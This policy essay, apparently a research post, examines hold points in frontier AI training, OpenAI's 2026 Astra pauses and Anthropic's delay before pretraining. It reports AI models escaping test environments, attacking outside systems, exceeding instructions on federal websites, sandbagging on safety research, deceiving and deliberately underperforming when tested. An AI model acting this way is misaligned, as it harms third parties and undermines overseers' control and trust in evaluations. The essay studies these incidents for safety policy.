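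Better elicitation can reveal an ability after training has ended, so Anthropic's old rule set a time limit as well as a compute interval. A developer who finds a better technique needs to retest models that have already passed.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately perform worse.

Thorough tests take weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU Code's guidance that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three weeks evaluating it. Three holds of four weeks would add 84 days to the 96-day run, and 48 such holds would add over three and a half years. Any plan with frequent holds must therefore use quick tests at most of them, and quick tests are likely to miss more.

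Some simple arithmetic shows how much a pass is worth. Let the chance that a model is dangerous be 10 per cent before testing, and let the test catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and the test misses 20 of them. The 900 safe ones all pass. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is therefore

20 / (20 + 900) ≈ 2.2%

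This is a large improvement on 10 per cent but still above the 1 per cent break-even point in the earlier example, so a developer facing those costs should take strict precautions anyway. To bring the chance down to 1 per cent, the test would have to catch about 91 per cent of dangerous models.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
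| 80% | 2.2% |
| 91% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

These figures apply to a test of the finished model. A quarter of the way through training, some of the models that will eventually be dangerous don't yet have the ability. If half of them have it by then, the same test would catch 40 of the 100 and miss 60. A model that passed would still have a 60 in 960 chance, or about 6 per cent, of being dangerous when finished.

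Testing again helps if the second test makes different mistakes. Two independent tests that each catch 80 per cent of dangerous models would leave about a 0.4 per cent chance that a model that passes both is dangerous. If both tests fail for the same reason, such as a poor prompt, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 2.2 per cent. Successive holds that use the same tests are likely to share many failures.

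More holds can also mean more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models, and the results are independent, a safe run with ten holds would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A company that lost weeks to each false alarm might start to dismiss alarms. Reactor operators have less of this problem, because they can repeat a doubtful neutron count in minutes.

### What a hold can block

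A hold point can block further training, use of the model inside the company, or release to the public, without blocking all three.

| What the hold blocks | What can continue | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Use of models that have already passed | Theft of saved weights |
| Internal use | Training and safety tests | Theft, and harmful actions during training |
| Public release | Training and internal use | Theft, harmful actions during training, and misuse or sabotage inside the company |

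Companies have usually concentrated on testing models before release. METR objects that this treats unreleased models as completely safe, even though employees could misuse them and misaligned models could do harm within the company. It asks for earlier evaluations, stronger security throughout development and better forecasts before training. Anthropic's current pause on general release, described by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, is a hold at the release stage. It gives the company time to improve its safeguards, but doesn't by itself stop employees from using the same models for research. The title and subtitle of *Beware delaying public deployment* warn against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal use.

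This comparison partly answers premise 1. Security against theft and isolation of the training environment have to be in place before a run produces a dangerous checkpoint, and nobody can be sure when that will happen. Filters on customers' requests can wait until tests have shown what the model can do, provided the company doesn't release it first. The precautions needed early are mostly general, and those that depend on knowing the specific danger can often come later.

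The most demanding security is one exception, because it may take longer to build than the run itself. A developer who puts it off until a test indicates danger could leave a dangerous model on inadequately protected computers for months. To start building in time, the developer would need at least a rough forecast of the run's hazards.

### A fixed wait before internal use

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published in November 2026, Anna Wang proposes a rule to control internal use. Developers would regularly take checkpoints during training and send an auditor a hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. The company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until X calendar days had passed. X might start at 10 and perhaps rise to 90, since some problems with more capable models,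 such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of models, take longer to find.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It would set a minimum level of capability, to leave out harmless models, and allow an emergency exception for a specific incident. The rule therefore relies only on ranking models by capability.

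Training would continue during the wait. If a developer filed a checkpoint every five days and X were 10, employees on day 30 could use the checkpoint from day 20 while the company tested the ones from days 25 and 30. Wang gives two reasons against also blocking the next stage of training. Developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, because each one would delay training. The delays would also create an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods accumulate during a delay and developers can apply them all at once when it ends.

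The first reason applies only if developers choose when to submit a checkpoint. A regulator could instead fix the holds in advance, for instance at every tenth of the planned compute, though developers might respond by splitting up or relabelling their runs. The second reason is stronger against long pauses than short ones. A hold of a few days leaves little time for better methods to build up, but a hold of several months might well be followed by a larger jump in capability, which hold points are supposed to prevent.

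Letting training continue has its own drawbacks. The wait would not protect against theft or harmful actions during RL. If testing one checkpoint revealed a serious problem, the company would by then have a more capable checkpoint, possibly with a worse version of the same problem.

### Waits of 14 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a longer wait written into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but favours a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. According to *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the plan would initially make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one, and the wait could later become much longer.

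Anthropic is trying a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. Amodei has said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The restriction is narrower than Wang's, which would block every internal use except safety testing.

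Amodei compares the wait to a control rod that keeps the automation of AI research from accelerating out of control. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated its effect on the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI). They used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that simulates how AI could speed up its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

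The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the wait applies to each new model. But they are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how much AI contributes to research.

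Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. In an earlier post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waits with a cap on the share of compute a company can spend on capabilities research. They rate caps as about as good as waits or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more long-term benefits.

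That post also discusses a "freeze", under which companies could not use any model above a chosen level of capability for AI research. A freeze is closer to a reactor's hold point than a fixed wait is, because it depends on a measurement, whereas a fixed wait ends regardless of the test results. A regulator could require both a minimum number of days and a satisfactory result, but would then need to decide what result was good enough.

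Patel supports the waiting period but would require companies to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel thinks this would help developers improve alignment. Public use would expose a model to far more situations than a testing team could invent, making rare behaviours more likely to appear. It would also expose the public to any danger the tests had missed. A company withholding a model because its misuse filters weren't ready could not start the 90 days until it had fixed them.

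The length of the wait limits which tests a company can finish. The EU Code recommends four weeks for an evaluation, so 60 days would allow two consecutive evaluations and 90 days would allow three. Anthropic's 14 days is half the time needed for one. Unless the company also required a satisfactory result, it could begin using the model for capabilities research with the evaluation half finished.

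## How OpenAI and Anthropic revised training plans in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work on an unreleased model, Astra, because tests suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. Constantin (*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026) thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed a training run before it began.

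### What OpenAI had forecast

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks, assigns levels to dangerous abilities. A model reaches Critical, the top level for hacking, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

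In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models were likely to reach High cybersecurity risk, the level below Critical (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Two months later, the company released the first model it treated as High, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

OpenAI published three posts about Astra in August and early September, and none mentions an earlier forecast that the model would reach Critical. The company may have made one privately, so outsiders can't tell whether forecasting failed or nobody made a forecast.

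There was reason to expect rapid progress, since AISI's February estimate implied that the length of hacking tasks models could complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 by August. But OpenAI doesn't define its Critical threshold by task length, so even someone who trusted this trend would have had to guess when a model would reach that threshold.

### What the tests found

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments. Anthropic had used the same kind of worst-case rule for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

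OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided the confirmation on September 1. If the company had waited for it before tightening security, work on Astra would have continued under the old controls for another 25 days.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

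In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

The perfect score is of limited use for grading because a test can't measure ability beyond its maximum score. The expert tests are much closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical, but that definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover a browser and an operating system, so the final rating involved some judgement.

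OpenAI hasn't said which checkpoint it tested in August, how earlier checkpoints scored, or when it had last run such tests. The ability could have appeared abruptly or built up over weeks. Astra was already in training in July, when OpenAI paused some of that training. It may therefore have reached Critical while running on systems whose security OpenAI later judged too weak for it.

### What OpenAI stopped

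OpenAI paused training several times in the summer of 2026, for different reasons. The first pause came after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked another company's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it explained on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

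The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* dates the first restrictions to July 20. If the RL pause began then, it ended around August 3, a few days before the announcement about Astra. The pause is evidence that a company can interrupt training, but a security failure caused it, not a capability test.

The August 7 finding led to a different stop, which covered any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, including some training and testing. Many of these jobs were still waiting on August 18, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

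OpenAI also delayed the release. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on August 7 that it needed "a little longer", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports. OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run, which was for future versions of Astra. In the meantime, it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment" (*Will Anthropic slow down?*, 2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some small experimental runs on hold.

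This hold lasted at least ten days, or 39 days if it began on July 20. It is also unclear whether OpenAI interrupted the run or delayed its start. On August 18 the company called it a "planned" run that was on hold, but on September 1 it wrote about restarting a paused run.

Of all OpenAI's decisions, this one is the most like starting up a reactor in steps. The comparison is weaker if a problem appears only at full scale, because small runs would reveal a model's tendency to break rules only if that tendency was already present after a small amount of RL.

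### The conditions for restarting

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it held the larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of the training environment, and restarted once the new requirements were in place. It therefore seems to have written much of its condition for restarting after it stopped, though a true hold point has that condition from the beginning.

OpenAI described the requirements in words, and they included stronger isolation from the internet and more evidence of aligned behaviour. It gave no score that a model had to reach and named no outside body that had to agree. Outsiders could therefore learn that OpenAI considered the requirements met, but they couldn't check that judgment.

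Writing the condition late has some merit. The July incident exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that a condition fixed in January might not have covered. A developer could set a minimum standard before the run and add to it if something unexpected happened.

OpenAI did publish some evidence about Astra's behaviour. It simulated the circumstances of the July incident and gave models very hard hacking tasks, with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date".

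That is a large improvement on one known problem, and a developer would want to test for it before restarting. It is weaker evidence about problems nobody had thought of. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research only later. The results also came from the existing Astra, while the large run would produce a later version with more RL.

### What the stops cost

In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published almost no figures. It did estimate that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Heath points out that this isn't 20 per cent of all the computing power the company uses, but still calls it a substantial tax. He thinks investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company.

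OpenAI's computing power stayed in use under the restrictions, however. The Next Web describes a chart of it and concludes that it "moved rather than stopped". The main loss was probably delay to particular projects. This makes a hold cheaper than the earlier estimate of about $40 million for four weeks of idle chips, but a hold on one run may also do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

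### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, about four weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that some of its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents had also escaped from a secure environment the weekend before. The security upgrades made after July had not been enough.

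OpenAI set its requirements, decided that it met them and restarted, but had to stop again within a month. This counts heavily against relying on a company's own judgement about when to resume. However, OpenAI did stop, and it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

In an essay on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This agrees with the reports from September, and the reason was again a failure of containment.

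The length of the pause is less clear. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, thinks safety problems slowed OpenAI by around six weeks that autumn, but gives no source.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

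A grade based on capability would probably have missed this problem. GPT-6.1 Astra succeeded a model that OpenAI had just described as its best aligned, so a forecaster extending that trend would have expected better behaviour. OpenAI found the problem by testing the trained model, and those tests served as a hold before release.

It isn't known whether GPT-6.1 Astra came from the large run that restarted on August 28, or whether OpenAI changed its later training because of the results. If the run that OpenAI had held back until it had more evidence of alignment still produced a badly aligned model, then the smaller runs did not reveal the problem in advance.

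### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training too. Both companies had therefore paused work in response to events.

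On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic had decided that these models would need better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

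He also did not point to a dangerous ability that the company expected the new model to have. This is another counterexample to premise 2, because Anthropic only needed to believe that the next model would be capable enough to deserve better protection than the last one. The delay also leaves time for the precautions that take longest to build. OpenAI spent much of August moving Astra's training to more secure systems when the model already existed, whereas Anthropic planned to do such work before there was a new model to steal.

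Amodei's paragraph gives a length of time and a general aim, but doesn't specify how good the security must be before pretraining can begin. "At least" six weeks allows for more time if the work isn't finished, but outsiders can't know what would extend the wait.

Some readers doubted whether the delay was real. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some new models and would now use its computers for later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. That is a reason to believe the stated dates, but it doesn't show that the company would otherwise have started in November.

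### How much six weeks achieves

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose simulation Gould and Bostock used, estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay. Lifland writes that its median result was only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days, though the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is small because Anthropic would postpone one pretraining run while the rest of its research continued. Researchers could keep improving their methods and apply the improvements when the run began. The same forecasters expect a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research, if the company maintains the wait as AI automates more of that research. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar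 work by about four. Its effect is larger because it would apply to successive models, while the pretraining delay happens once.

These figures measure time but not how Anthropic uses it. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the hold barely delays the dangerous model. A hold meant to get precautions ready is better judged by whether they are ready when it ends than by how much it delays the model.

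Lifland would go much further than Amodei. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, the group would want US companies to go as slowly as they could without losing.

The group also disagrees with Amodei about how to slow down. It prefers caps on the computing power that companies can use for AI research to a rule that blocks models above a capability threshold until their safeguards improve. The threshold rule is close to what OpenAI tried with Astra, and it requires somebody to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Under a cap, nobody has to make that decision or grade a particular run. But a cap would slow harmless and dangerous research alike, and a developer would still need some way to choose precautions for the runs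 it was allowed to do.

### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI defined Critical, tested Astra, wrote the conditions for resuming and decided that it had met them. John Strand, who owns a security firm, objected to this kind of arrangement soon after the first announcement. He said that AI companies had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not adopted them themselves (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). He wanted outside oversight with some form of accountability.

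OpenAI said on August 7 that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra. Such tests could catch an underestimate of the model's abilities, but they don't give the testers any power over when training resumes. OpenAI mentioned no outside approval when it restarted the large run.

Amodei proposes that the law take some of these decisions away from companies. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Each company would also have to admit the kind of inside evaluators that Kaplan favours. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

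In August, an inside evaluator could have seen how earlier checkpoints of Astra scored, and checked before August 28 whether the new security worked as OpenAI described. They might still have missed the weaknesses that appeared in September, since OpenAI's own engineers missed them.

The compulsory risk assessment is harder. If it must be finished before training starts, it has to rely on forecasts, earlier models and worst-case assumptions. Lifland supports the requirement, but he expects that disputes over which runs to block will be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block runs, because he trusts companies less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own.

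### Pressure from rivals

A company that stops alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's estimate. If research continues and the delay sets progress back by only two or three days, Anthropic should lose only a few days of its research lead. Both claims could be partly right, because the next product might reach customers six weeks late even if the company's methods hardly fell behind. But it is hard to argue that the same delay has a large effect on either the pace of dangerous AI or Anthropic's position and almost none on the other.

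Constantin notes that in February Anthropic retreated from an earlier pledge to pause, on the grounds that its rivals would continue regardless. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly argues that a single laboratory that paused would fall behind without achieving much for safety. It proposes a conditional pause that laboratories in several countries would begin together, with some means of verification.

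RogerDearnaley uses a hypothetical example to make the case against stopping alone. A careful company might think things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping would then look like a bad bet.

The sum changes if stopping might persuade others to stop. Let q be the chance of that, and suppose things go well 95 per cent of the time when everyone slows down. Stopping is better when

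0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

which requires q to be above about 57 per cent. A company that expects to be ignored should carry on, by this reasoning, and one with a good chance of being followed should stop. That gives companies a reason to seek an agreement first.

One obvious weakness of the argument is that every company can believe it is the careful one. The argument also assumes that stopping is permanent. A company can pause one run for a few weeks without giving the technology to a rival, and OpenAI was still among the leaders after two pauses in three months.

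At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause that would include rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. A few days later, Altman said that paying more attention to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, Bloomberg, 2026).

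In their November essay, Altman and Brockman ask for shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, perhaps based on the loss measure Pachocki had proposed. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) adds that the proposal, unlike Amodei's, doesn't mention a role for government. Until somebody settles these points, a company deciding whether to stop has the same incentives as before.

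The US government has given little help to anyone who wants to slow down. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop its progress because it was so far ahead of China. Condon reports that Trump had agreed that week to share information about AI dangers with China's president, but suggested afterwards that he planned no crackdown at home.

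Some of the pressure to train quickly comes from concern about safety. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote in September that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness and called the idea of racing at all costs absurd.

Nick Mo, who runs another security company, told Muncaster in August that openly released models already had hacking abilities similar to Astra's, so keeping a model from legitimate customers would make defence harder. "Similar" is probably too strong, because one of the best open models stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. But Mo's argument gets stronger as open models improve. It applies mainly to holds on release, because OpenAI could stop training, improve its security and still give defenders access to a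 model it had already tested.
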